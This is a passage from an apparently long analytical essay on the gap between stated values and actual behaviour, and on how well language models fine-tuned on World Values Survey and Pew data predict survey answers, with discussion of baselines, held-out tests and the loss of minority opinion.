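Values are broad goals, such as security or tradition, while attitudes concern particular things, such as a law or a group of people. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) compared the ten values in Schwartz's theory with common behaviours that express them, and found that the relation varied greatly from one value to another.

| Relation to matching behaviour | Values |
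|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure explains why some values predict behaviour better than others. Most people keep their promises to friends and look after a sick relative, whether or not they rank benevolence highly, because others expect it of them. Hardly anyone expects a person to take risks for the thrill of it, so the people who take such risks are mostly those who value excitement.

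It is plausible that norms hide the effect of values, but this isn't settled. If they do, values should predict common behaviours less well than rare ones, and a later test in four countries, with Schwartz among the researchers, found no such difference. Nor did that test find that values predicted behaviour better when they were more important to people. Using another method, *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) found instead that the relation grows stronger the more important a value is to someone, even for spending on clothing and footwear, which a household budget limits. But its participants, too, reported their own behaviour.

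The father of the woman with the job offer in the capital may object because he fears for her safety or what the neighbours will think. Those concerns fall mainly under security and conformity, two values that relate only weakly to behaviour, so a model could know exactly how he rates both and still have little idea of what he will do.

A value can also be very important to someone but irrelevant to what they are doing. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a value trait, which is someone's lasting priority, from a value state, which is the importance of a value during a particular act. In one study, the researchers asked 374 people, seven times a day for a week, what they had been doing in the last 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them while they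 did it. In another, they related 703 people's lasting priorities to how often they did each of 209 everyday things. Values were meaningfully related to behaviour in both studies, but a person who values benevolence highly is only more responsive to opportunities for kindness and won't act on all of them. A values survey measures the trait, but behaviour also depends on the state.

Skimina and colleagues also describe acts that express opposite values in different people. One man might join a march because he enjoys excitement and another because he wants to defend tradition. The two effects can cancel out, leaving no correlation between values and marching even though values motivated both men. The links between values and behaviour may also vary between societies, and *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (2019) questions how universal they are. A model that has learned how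 people in one country act on tradition can't safely assume that people in another act on it the same way.

### General attitudes and specific acts

How closely the question matched the behaviour explains much of the disagreement between studies. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) describe every attitude and behaviour by four elements: action, target, context and time. They reviewed earlier research and found strong relations between attitudes and behaviour only where at least the action and the target matched. This is now called the compatibility principle.

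Davidson and Jaccard reported in 1979 that women's general attitudes to contraception correlated at only 0.08 with whether they used the pill, while a more specific measure of attitude correlated at 0.57. Neither measure is wrong, because a woman can approve of contraception but not need it, or prefer another method.

In another case, most of the Saudi husbands supported women working outside the home, but most of those who had not heard the others' answers took the gift card instead of signing their own wives up for the job service. Agreeing that women in general should be allowed to work is different from choosing whether to sign up one's own wife for a particular service. A man whose wife did not want a job could agree with the statement and take the card without contradicting himself.

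Questions about values tend to be very general, so the principle implies that they will predict single acts poorly but do better with patterns of action. The arithmetic of averages shows why. Suppose that a value has a correlation of $r_1$ with each of $k$ acts, and that any two of the acts have a correlation of $a$ with each other. The correlation between the value and a person's average over all $k$ acts is then

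$$r_k = r_1\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,a}}.$$

If $r_1$ is 0.2 and $a$ is 0.1, the correlation is 0.46 for ten acts and 0.58 for fifty. Any one act also depends on the weather, money and who else is there, but these influences partly cancel out over many acts. A model can therefore use how much a man cares about the environment to predict fairly well whether he leads a greener life than his neighbours, but it should not say with confidence whether he will take the bus on a particular day.

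### Counting people in church

Most research on values relies on what people say they do, so its measures of behaviour share some of the faults of its measures of values. A few researchers have instead compared people's answers with conduct that someone else observed. The WVS asks people how often they attend religious services, which observers can count.

*What the Polls Don't Show* (Hadaway, Marler and Chaves, 1993) compared reported church attendance with head counts from Protestant churches in one Ohio county and from Catholic dioceses across the United States. Actual attendance was about half what people reported in polls. *Religious Worship Attendance in America* (Pope, 2023) used location data from more than two million American phones. About 5% of the owners went to a place of worship weekly, while roughly 22% of people claim to in surveys. The phone figure is probably too low because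 some people leave their phones at home, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Americans overstate their attendance at religious services more than most Europeans do. *Exceptional Behavior or Exceptional Identity?* (Brenner, 2011) compared survey answers about attendance with time diaries, in which people list everything they did on a given day without being asked about religion. The gap was large in the United States and Canada, and there was little or none in most of the European countries studied. The United States is more devout than most of Europe, but survey answers exaggerate the difference.

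Brenner argues that many respondents overstate how often they attend church because they treat the question as one about who they are. A woman who thinks of herself as a churchgoer says she goes weekly, even though she missed three of the last four Sundays. If so, the people who care most about religion exaggerate their attendance most, and religious values will correlate more strongly with reported attendance than with real attendance. A model trained on survey answers about both values and attendance would learn the stronger correlation.

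### Trust games

WVS respondents say whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful in dealing with people. Economists have compared answers to this question with behaviour in the trust game. One player receives some money and can show trust by sending any part of it to a second player. The experimenter doubles or triples the amount sent, and the second player can show trustworthiness by choosing to give some back.

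In *Measuring Trust* (2000), Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues ran a version of the trust game with Harvard undergraduates. Students' answers to the survey question about trust were poor predictors of how much money they sent but better predictors of how much they returned, so the question seemed to measure trustworthiness more than trust. Questions about past conduct, such as whether students lent money to friends, better predicted how much they sent. This fits the compatibility principle, because lending money resembles sending it.

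Fehr, Fischbacher and colleagues found the reverse of the Harvard result when they ran a trust game with ordinary German households for *A Nation-Wide Laboratory* (2003). Answers about trust predicted how much people sent but not how much they gave back. In *Understanding Trust*, Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales (2013) offer a way to reconcile such findings. In their account, the survey question mainly measures what people expect of others, but players also send money because they are generous or don't mind risk. How well the question predicts what players send then depends on how much their generosity and tolerance for risk vary, which may well differ between Harvard students and German households.

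The World Values Survey's trust question describes countries better than individuals. *How Much Should We Trust the World Values Survey Trust Question?* (Johnson and Mislin, 2012) combined results from trust games run around the world. In countries where more people said in the survey that most people can be trusted, players also tended to send more money to their partners.

### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

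The largest comparison, *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), tested whether employees who were handed a lost wallet would write to its owner. Research assistants walked into banks, hotels, theatres, post offices and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries, handed a wallet to an employee, said they had found it outside, and left. The wallets were transparent and contained a key, a shopping list and business cards with an email address. Some also held the equivalent of about $13.

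Across more than 17,000 wallets, employees reported 40% of those without money and 51% of those with it. Money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In three countries the researchers also tried a larger sum, about $94, and the rate rose further, to 72%. The Americans they asked to predict the results expected more money to lead to fewer reports. So people can misjudge how values guide others' conduct, much as the Saudi husbands misjudged each other's opinions.

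The share of employees who reported a lost wallet ranged from well under a quarter in China to about three quarters in Switzerland. In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?*, the same team (Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues) compared these rates with a range of survey measures and found that several were strongly correlated with them. The correlations were strongest for questions about trust in people generally and about moral obligations that extend beyond family and friends. This is good evidence for survey data, because the answers were a useful guide to what other people in the same country did with a stranger's wallet when they did not know anyone was studying them.

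Some of the differences between countries may come from how the researchers measured honesty. Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China for *Unraveling Controversies over Civic Honesty Measurement* (2023), and also sent someone back to ask for the wallet. Few employees had emailed the owner, as in the original experiment, but far more had kept the wallet safe for someone to collect. Cultures differ in what they expect an honest person to do with a lost wallet, so the same behaviour can mean different things in different places, just as the same survey answer can.

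### Countries and persons

A survey question can rank countries well and still reveal almost nothing about which of two neighbours will return a wallet. Suppose that a researcher had survey answers and observed conduct for people in many countries. Let $s_A$ be the share of the variation in answers that lies between countries, and $s_B$ the same share for behaviour. The correlation across everyone in the data is

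$$r_{\text{all}} = \sqrt{s_A s_B}\;r_{\text{countries}} + \sqrt{(1-s_A)(1-s_B)}\;r_{\text{within}},$$

where $r_{\text{countries}}$ is the correlation between the country averages and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation among people in the same country. If a tenth of the variation lies between countries on both measures, the country averages have a correlation of 0.9 and there is no relation at all within countries, the overall correlation is only 0.09. It would be an ecological fallacy to infer from the 0.9 that a trusting person is an honest one.

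The country-level figure can be high for several reasons. Chance differences between individuals cancel out in an average of 1,200 people. Wealth, courts and police may make people both more trusting and more willing to return property, without either causing the other. The trust question also asks respondents to judge other people, so when many in one country say that most people can be trusted, they are partly reporting what tends to happen there when someone loses a wallet.

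The wallet data can't show whether stated values predict an individual's behaviour, because nobody gave the employees a values questionnaire. The trust games do test this, and their results conflict. A developer could therefore reasonably use a survey-trained model to guess in which of two countries a lost wallet is more likely to be returned, but Tannenbaum and colleagues' findings don't justify using it to judge whether a particular employee or job applicant is honest.

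### The same gap in language models

Language models' questionnaire answers are also a weak guide to what they choose elsewhere. The tests so far used ordinary models rather than survey-trained ones, but they are relevant to survey training because many developers use a questionnaire to check a model's values.

For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 Reddit posts in which people asked for advice about work, money, studies, relationships or ethics. Two models wrote an action for each of Schwartz's ten values in every situation, and the researchers grouped the actions into 15,000 four-option questions. In one question, a father wants to take his three-year-old son to his new partner's house, although he and the boy's mother had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The mother can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify the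 agreement, focus on the fun the boy will have, or remind the father of the family traditions they meant to uphold.

Ten models answered both these dilemmas and Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. The researchers then compared how highly each model rated each value with how often it chose the matching action. The correlation between the two was 0.32 on average. For 47 Americans who did the questionnaire and about 107 of the dilemmas, it was 0.41.

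The difference between 0.32 and 0.41 means very little, because each correlation is calculated across only ten values. With ten points, a correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. The human sample was small and entirely American, and participants made the same choice only 69% of the time when a dilemma was repeated with the options in a different order. The study also didn't observe actual behaviour. Choosing from a list what one would do about a stranger's child is closer to answering a questionnaire than to acting, so the gap between stated values and actual behaviour could be larger or smaller than the gap measured here.

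The options may not have measured values cleanly either. Two experts identified the intended value of an action correctly about 91% of the time, but people also choose an action because it is likely to work. A mother who cares about tradition may still propose a meeting because a lecture on family traditions would probably start a quarrel. The human choices, averaged over the participants, had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' choices, which is consistent with most of the dilemmas having a sensible answer that both people and models usually chose.

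In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues told four of the models which value to look for. These models picked the matching action 88.7% of the time on average, but did somewhat worse when told to answer as a person who holds the value. The largest drop was 6.6 points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. A persona prompt that correctly describes someone's values may still produce choices that don't fit those values.

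Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, built a test called ValueActionLens to see whether the gap between a model's stated values and its actions depends on country and topic. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health, work and religion, and paired each of the 132 combinations with each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory. They generated 14,784 actions, one that fits the value and one that goes against it for every pairing. A model first stated how far it agreed with the value in that setting, and in a separate task chose between the two actions. The researchers averaged over eight wordings of each task.

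Across the seven models, each model's stated value conflicted with its chosen action in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 pairings. The direction of the conflict varied by model. In 1,385 pairings, GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the seven, rejected a value but chose the action that favoured it, and it did the reverse in only 36. Claude Sonnet 4 more often agreed with a value and then chose the action against it, in 903 pairings compared with 203 the other way.

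Shen and colleagues' main measure makes the gap look larger. It is the F1 score, which here reflects how well statements and choices coincide on the values a model rejects:

$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{2b+m},$$

where $b$ is the number of pairings in which the model rejects the value in both tasks and $m$ is the number of conflicts. The scores ran from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. Models agree with most values, so $b$ is small, and even a modest number of conflicts pulls the score down. The researchers estimate that random answers would score about 0.3. The conflict rate gives a similar impression of models that are inconsistent but far from random. If a model agreed with 80% of the values and chose the agreeing action 80% of the time, with no connection between the two, 32% of the pairings would conflict.

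Some of the conflicts may not be real. Annotators from the countries concerned checked 90 of the actions and judged 88% of them correct, so faulty actions could be almost as common as conflicts. Other conflicts are debatable. In one example, a model endorsed loyalty in the context of religion in the United States, then chose the action of publicly criticising members of one's religious group when disagreeing with them, which many loyal people do.

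The differences between countries are more worrying for survey training. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines, and Llama 3.3 scored 0.52 for France and 0.30 for Uganda. If newer models show the same pattern, a questionnaire is a less reliable check on a model's choices for the countries where developers most want survey data.

### Forecasts and ideals

A model trained only on stated values learns what people answer but not what they do afterwards. Its data don't show what people would give up by acting, whether they have the opportunity, what they did last time or who is watching. The model may have learned some of this from web text, but survey training doesn't connect that knowledge to the answers. To learn the connection, it would need both answers and observed conduct from the same people. For conduct, the WVS has only a few questions about past acts,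 such as whether the respondent has signed a petition. Training on each respondent's full set of answers would at least relate those acts to the person's values, but respondents may exaggerate what they have done, as some do about going to church.

How much the gap between stated values and behaviour matters depends on what someone wants from the model. A teacher explaining what parents in Jordan hope to pass on to their children needs to know the parents' ideals. Stated values are the right evidence for that, even if the parents often fall short of them. The same is true for a translator choosing a word that readers won't find disrespectful. But anyone who asks how many people will turn up, pay, report a found wallet or let a daughter leave home needs to predict behaviour. LaPiere's 128 replies were decent evidence of what American hotel owners in the 1930s were willing to put in writing.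 A Chinese couple relying on those replies would have expected to be turned away, when nearly every establishment on the route would have accepted them.

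## How well survey-trained models predict survey answers

A model that could predict survey answers would be useful, even though those answers are a flawed record of what people value and only loosely predict what they do. A polling firm could use it to test a questionnaire, or to decide which groups to interview in larger numbers, before paying for any interviews. Researchers can also test this ability fairly easily by holding back some of the answers and comparing the model's predictions with them.

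Training on surveys improves a model's predictions of survey answers, often by a lot, and sometimes on questions that weren't in the training data. But some of the tests are easier than they look, and a very simple program might match some of the scores.

### Prompting without training

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues built an early test, GlobalOpinionQA, from questions in the World Values Survey (WVS) and Pew's international polls. According to Wedgwood and colleagues, the test showed that models answering on behalf of a country sometimes gave stereotyped reasons.

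Newer models' answers still differ widely from people's. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked four models WVS questions in a language other than English, without naming a country, three gave answers slightly further from those of people interviewed in that language than their English answers were. Asking for a prediction about a named country helped mainly on religion, gender roles and work, and less on democracy and trust in institutions. Even then, GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 but came only 0.07 closer to the human ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved slightly more but gave a usable prediction for only 79% of the questions.

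Abels and colleagues gave models more information, in the form of short descriptions of real WVS respondents based on their answers to the items behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. A Ghanaian woman who rated the importance of God at 10 and said that one can't be too careful with people might be described as devout and wary of strangers. The model then gave a probability for each possible answer to a question that was not among those items, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over many respondents to predict the country's average answer.

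Tests in ten countries with about a dozen models compared value personas (written descriptions of a person's values) with other prompts. For most combinations of model and country, the personas predicted the average survey answer better than a country name or a demographic description did. The improvement was largest in countries such as Ghana, where ordinary prompts do badly. The personas also worked better than a list of the person's raw answers, and adding the person's nationality made only a modest difference.

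The method can estimate how survey respondents would have answered a question they weren't asked, but it only works for countries where a survey team has already interviewed people. Some of the test questions concerned religion and morality, which the descriptions partly cover, so questions about unrelated subjects might be harder to predict.

Unfamiliar questions seem to be harder. Morris, Leff and Enns compared AI respondents with real polls in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, which published the comparison, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. Still, the result is what one would expect if models have read about hundreds of polls on Trump and few on the other subjects. According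 to Pew Research Center, studies have also found that AI estimates caricature groups, capture Democrats' views better than Republicans', and make the public look more united than it is.

### What to compare a score with

In the invented country A, 30% of people call leisure time very important, 40% rather important, 20% not very important and 10% not at all important. A model that correctly predicts 40% of respondents' answers there does no better than a program that always answers "rather important" and uses no information about the individuals.

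A model that knew country A perfectly, and gave each answer as often as people there do, would do worse than that program. Its chance of matching a randomly chosen respondent is

$$0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.30.$$

A model's accuracy at predicting individuals' answers means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. A program that always makes that guess can also score higher than a model that has learned the whole distribution of responses.

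The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it compares whole response distributions. The perfect model scores 0, and the program that always gives the same answer scores 0.23. An even guess, which gives each of the four answers a probability of 25%, scores 0.13, so it is the harder baseline to beat in country A on this measure.

No model should be expected to reach 0 on real data, because surveys contain chance error. If an analyst randomly splits country A's 1,200 respondents into two halves, the halves will typically be about 0.02 apart. The analyst can then calculate how far a model has come from guessing towards the agreement between the two halves:

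$$G = \frac{d_{\text{guess}} - d_{\text{model}}}{d_{\text{guess}} - d_{\text{halves}}}.$$

A model with a distance of 0.08 has a $G$ of $(0.13-0.08)/(0.13-0.02)$, or about 45%. If the sample had only 60 people, its two halves would typically be about 0.08 apart. The model would then be as close to the survey as the two halves are to each other, and it would be hard to tell from the data whether a better model existed.

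The prompted models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested gave one answer per question, which limits how closely they could match divided opinion. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, even the better answer is 0.40 away from the actual split. GPT-5.4's average distance when predicting was 0.27. Whether that is close to the best possible with one answer per question depends on how divided people were on the 101 questions.

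### New questions

A test shows different things depending on which data researchers hold out of training. If only the respondents are new, the model can rely on how other people answered the same question. If the question is new, the model has to infer the answer from related questions. If the country is new, it can't rely on other answers from that country, and if the year is new, it has to predict how opinions have changed.

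The best evidence for survey training comes from testing models on questions they were not trained on. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four open models to reproduce how 22 groups of Americans, such as people in the South or college graduates, distributed their answers to 3,229 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. They then tested the models on about 500 questions from Pew polls outside the training set, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

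| Wasserstein distance from the human answers | Pew questions on new topics | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, trained | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row is similar to the comparison between two halves. The researchers drew new samples from the original respondents and measured how far those samples were from the full set.

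Across the four models, training reduced the distance by 32% to 40% on the new topics and 34% to 42% on the General Social Survey, compared with the best prompt for each model. The abstract gives a maximum of 46%, which doesn't follow from the distances in the results. Before training, Llama-2-7B was barely better than guessing. After training, it was about half of the way from guessing to the resampled human answers, and Llama-3-70B was 57% of the way on the new topics and 64% on the General Social Survey.

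This is impressive, particularly on the General Social Survey, where both the questions and the respondents were new to the models. The Pew test is a little easier because the American Trends Panel interviews the same people repeatedly, so the training data may include other answers from some of the test respondents.

Suh and colleagues checked whether training had taught the models about particular groups or only brought them closer to Americans in general. They gave a model one group's name and compared its predictions with another group's answers. People with similar schooling give similar answers, and the trained model's predictions followed the same pattern, while the untrained model's did not. Training also helped with four age groups that were left out of the training data. For these groups, it closed 45% of the gap between Llama-2-7B's prompted answers and the resampled human ones,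 compared with 47% for the groups that were included.

More training data would improve the predictions, but slowly. A quarter of the training set produced about three quarters of the improvement. By extending the trend, the researchers estimate that 25 times as much data, or around 80,000 questions, would reduce Mistral-7B's distance on the new topics from 0.096 to 0.07, which is still more than twice the human figure.

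The table shows that trained models do much better on questions they have not seen than models that researchers only prompted. They may still do less well on these questions than on ones they have seen, and Abels and colleagues cite this work as evidence that they do. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond the United States. Many American polls ask about matters that divide Democrats and Republicans, so a model that learns where each party stands can answer many new questions. Cao and colleagues (2025) trained models on the WVS to match the answers of whole countries, and a single division of this kind may be less useful for that task.

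### New groups, old questions

Tests on new groups can be much less demanding. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided the 2,012 people the WVS interviewed in Singapore into 98 overlapping groups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, and found each group's most common answer to each of 214 questions. They trained seven open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 50 of the groups and tested them on the other 48, which combined age with religion, age with ethnicity, or ethnicity with religion.

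On average, the models gave a test group's most common answer 45.0% of the time before training and 62.4% after. Sailor2, a model for South-East Asian languages, improved from 35.6% to 72.0%, while Phi-4-mini gained only about three points. GPT-4.1 scored 57.4% without this training.

Tan and colleagues take the gain as a sign that models learned to combine traits, so that a model trained on Malays and on Muslims can answer for Malay Muslims. But in Singapore these are almost the same people. Several of the supposedly unseen groups were nearly identical to groups in the training set:

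| Group in the test | People | Group in training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Buddhists | 517 | Buddhists | 525 |
| Chinese with no religion | 451 | People with no religion | 472 |
| Malay Muslims | 227 | Malays | 236 |
| Indian Hindus | 109 | Hindus | 111 |

A model could answer for Singapore's Chinese Buddhists by repeating answers it had memorised for the country's Buddhists, without combining traits. The models improved by about as much on groups that combine age with ethnicity, which overlap less with any one training group. They may have learned to combine traits, or they may have mostly learned one answer per question and given it for everyone.

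The questions make the second explanation plausible. On 49 of the 214, every group had the same most common answer. The paper also gives three examples of questions on which groups disagreed strongly: taxing the rich to help the poor, attendance at religious services, and fear of war. Among twelve groups defined by sex and age, the single best answer to these questions would be right for six, five and eight groups, respectively, or 53% of the time. If a program stored one answer per question and was right only 53% of the time on the other 165 questions, it would still score about 64% overall, which is more than the trained models' average of 62.4%. The true figure for the test groups could be somewhat different, since religion divides Singaporeans more than sex does, but most of the 165 questions are also less divisive than these three.

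Tan and colleagues compare the trained models with untrained ones and with GPT models, but their main results don't include this simple program. They should, because the training set contains all the information the program needs. A model could score well above the program only if it had learned something about how the groups differ.

They also warn that training makes the models less fair, because the relative difference in error between the best- and worst-predicted groups grew. Across groups defined by both age and ethnicity, the average error, as a share of the scale, ranged from 0.232 to 0.313 before training and from 0.145 to 0.215 after it. The worst error rose from 1.35 to 1.48 times the best. But the absolute difference shrank from 0.081 to 0.070, and predictions improved for every group. Predictions were still less accurate for older Malays than for young Chinese people, but it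 isn't clear that training increased this disparity in a way that would matter to them.

Training on the most common answer also does not teach a model what the minority in each group thinks. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) links survey fine-tuning to a loss of variation between cultures as well.

### New countries

A model can also seem to have learned about one country when it has only learned to give higher numbers. For *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele asked models how important God is, on a scale from 1 to 10, in prompts describing 63 kinds of people in China, Slovakia and the United States. For each model they trained, they picked the five descriptions for which its answers were most clearly wrong. They trained it on those people's most common answers to about 200 other questions, none about religion, and then asked about God again.

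The five worst descriptions for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, were all American. For Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model, they were all Chinese.

| Average change in distance from the human answers | Bielik-11B, trained on Americans | Qwen3-4B, trained on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| The five descriptions used in training | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |
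| Other Chinese | +50.2% | +27.6% |

The researchers' breakdown by country suggests that Bielik improved on the new question, about religion, simply because its answers rose for almost everyone after training. The researchers instead credit cultural knowledge that carried over from politics and family life. Before training, Bielik gave religious Americans scores that were too low. Asked to answer as an American man in his thirties or forties with a medium level of education, it said 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of such men said 10. The rise made its answers more accurate for the Americans in the training set and for Slovaks, whose average answer of 6.4 is close to the American 6.7, but much less accurate for people in China, where the average is 2.8.

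The paper's discussion section similarly describes a general shift instead of a correction for particular groups. If so, the better predictions for Slovaks aren't evidence that Bielik learned anything about Slovakia. Qwen's results are even odder, because training on the answers of mostly secular Chinese people moved its answers further towards religion.

The experiment used a single question, and Bielik's statistically significant result rests on five descriptions of people, so it doesn't show that training on one country always damages predictions for another. The results also show that an average over all countries can hide a large change for one of them. Bielik's distance for the Chinese descriptions rose by half, yet neither model's change across the 58 descriptions outside its training was statistically significant. A useful control would be to train the model on the same answers with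 the country names shuffled. If scores for Americans improved just as much, the model would not have learned anything about Americans in particular.

### New years

Suh and colleagues say their work leaves open questions about how opinions change over time. They trained on polls from waves 61 to 132 of the Pew panel, but their test set includes wave 26, so part of the test involves predicting earlier answers from later ones. A polling firm would need to predict future answers from past ones.

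A forecast also has to beat a very good baseline, which is to repeat the previous result. If 43% of respondents in a country called divorce justifiable in one wave of the WVS, 43% is a sensible guess for the next. If the real figure then moved by two points, a model that missed it by three would be less accurate than that guess.

Another reason old surveys make poor tests of forecasting is that the model may have been trained on the results. Tan and colleagues can't rule out that their models' training text included the WVS answers, although they doubt that this explains the gains. The next WVS wave offers a cleaner test, because its answers aren't public yet and about 60% of its questions should be repeats. A developer could publish a model's predictions now and later compare them with both the new answers and those from the previous wave. The other 40% or so of the questions would show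 how well the model predicts answers to new questions.

### How the method of asking changes the score

All of these comparisons assume that a model's answers are stable. Libovický tested this with 143 WVS questions and four small models. He had each model either give only a number or explain its reasoning first. He also compared always taking the most probable next word with drawing at random from the more probable ones, as chatbots usually do.

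When one Mistral model reasoned first and drew its words at random, its answers had a mean squared difference of 0.022 from American answers. That is a typical gap of about 0.15 per question on a scale from 0 to 1, comparable to the differences between Western countries. When the same model reasoned first but always took the most probable word, the mean squared difference was 0.188, a typical gap of about 0.43. The typical gap between Germany and Iran is 0.26 by the same calculation. With the same model and questions, a researcher could therefore report that the model resembles Americans about as closely as some other Western populations do, or that it is further from them than Germans are from Iranians, depending on how the model selects its words.

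How closely a model appears to match human answers also depends on the score used. In Libovický's results, two measures of that closeness, the mean squared difference and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, were only moderately correlated (0.47). He recommends letting models reason before answering, sampling dozens of answers and reporting several measures. This would make studies easier to compare, but it wouldn't show which of a model's possible answers a user will get.

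A model can also match the average answer to every question while combining the answers in ways that people don't. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across repeated runs for models, and then measured how much the resulting tables differed. Pairs of countries were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. The Mistral model was 1.62 away from the Americans with the settings that brought its average answers closest to theirs. The exact figure shouldn't carry much weight, because repeated runs of one model aren't really comparable to a sample of different people, but it does show that good averages don't guarantee realistic correlations between answers.

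Question wording and the order of the options affect models' answers too. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites Ceron and colleagues, who found that models changed their political answers when researchers rephrased a question or reordered the options. Libovický describes similar results by Rupprecht and colleagues with WVS questions, and notes that some of the shifts resembled human respondents' biases. A model that reproduces a survey should perhaps copy those biases, but its answers shouldn't shift in ways that people's don't.

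This instability is a particular problem when researchers train and test a model on the same questionnaire. Suppose a question about the importance of leisure uses a four-point scale on which "1" always means "very important" in training, and the model learns to answer "2" for country A. If a test reverses the scale so that "1" means "not at all important", a model that has learned about leisure in country A should answer "3". A model that has only learned which number to print will still answer "2". Both models would answer "2" on the original scale, so a test that keeps that scale can't distinguish them.

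Some of the improvement in Singapore probably came from learning to reply with a number. Before training, one model failed to give a usable number for half of the prompts about whether homosexuality is justifiable, and another failed on half of those about how often people use a mobile phone. Such failures affected up to 6.7% of a model's answers, and training removed most of them. Each failure counted as a wrong answer, so removing them could raise a model's score by a few points.

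The General Social Survey results are more convincing because a different organisation wrote the questions. But they were still multiple-choice questions for Americans, much like the ones in training. A stricter test would reword each question, reverse its scale and let the model answer in its own words, then check whether its answers still agreed with each other and with those of the people surveyed.

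## What training does to the range of opinion within a country

Suppose 60% of a group answer 1 to a question and 40% answer 4. A model that predicts 1 for every member of the group is right 60% of the time, and its answers have no spread at all. A model that hands out 1s and 4s at random in the true proportions has the full spread, but it is right only

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

of the time. A developer who keeps the more accurate model therefore keeps the one that has erased the minority. This happens with almost any question that divides people, because the largest share is never smaller than the sum of the squared shares.

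If the woman with the job offer asks such a model what men her father's age think about the matter, it may answer as though nobody in the country objects.

### Twelve countries, six questions

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Rojin Ziaei measured this loss with World Values Survey (WVS) answers from twelve countries. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, including age, sex, country, religion, trust in other people and rough position on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. The model had to give the number that person had chosen. Ziaei trained models on answers to 15 questions and tested them on 10,000 answers to six others. These asked about the importance of family, whether men make better political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable.

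For each question in each country, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human answers, then averaged these ratios. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and 0.5 means they vary half as much.

The most accurate of the 16 models was a version of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, that Ziaei had trained on the survey. Training raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9% and lowered its ratio from 0.64 to 0.50. A program that always gave the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%. A program that gave the most common answer in each country would have scored 63.2%, more than any of the models, even though its answers would not vary within a country. This second program has an unfair advantage because its answers come from the test data.

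| Country | Share of human spread kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 0.87 | 53.5% |
| Australia | 0.79 | 57.5% |
| United States | 0.73 | 53.1% |
| Germany | 0.71 | 56.9% |
| Netherlands | 0.70 | 58.9% |
| China | 0.60 | 53.9% |
| Brazil | 0.55 | 51.1% |
| Bangladesh | 0.33 | 62.9% |
| Indonesia | 0.28 | 68.2% |
| Kenya | 0.25 | 51.7% |
| Ethiopia | 0.16 | 66.5% |
| Nigeria | 0.11 | 60.9% |

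The model predicted nearly identical answers for Nigerians, and it scored well because many of them did choose the most common answer. A developer who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model represented Nigerians' opinions better than Americans'.

Two of the six questions pull every average down. Nearly everyone says that family is very important, so a model is rarely wrong if it gives that answer for everyone. On wife-beating, the model's answers did not vary within any of the eleven countries where interviewers asked the question (the British survey left it out). Without these two questions, the American ratio would be roughly 1 and the Nigerian ratio would be at most 0.17. On the questions that divide people, the model's answers for Americans varied about as much as real Americans' answers, while its answers for Nigerians hardly varied.

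Training can erase differences of opinion, as the question on wife-beating shows. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, the trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, which was correct for 79% of them. But the average answer was 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria, and real approval may be higher still if some respondents hid it from the interviewer. An organisation that used this model to plan a campaign against domestic violence in Kenya would see no sign that anyone there thought wife-beating could be justified.

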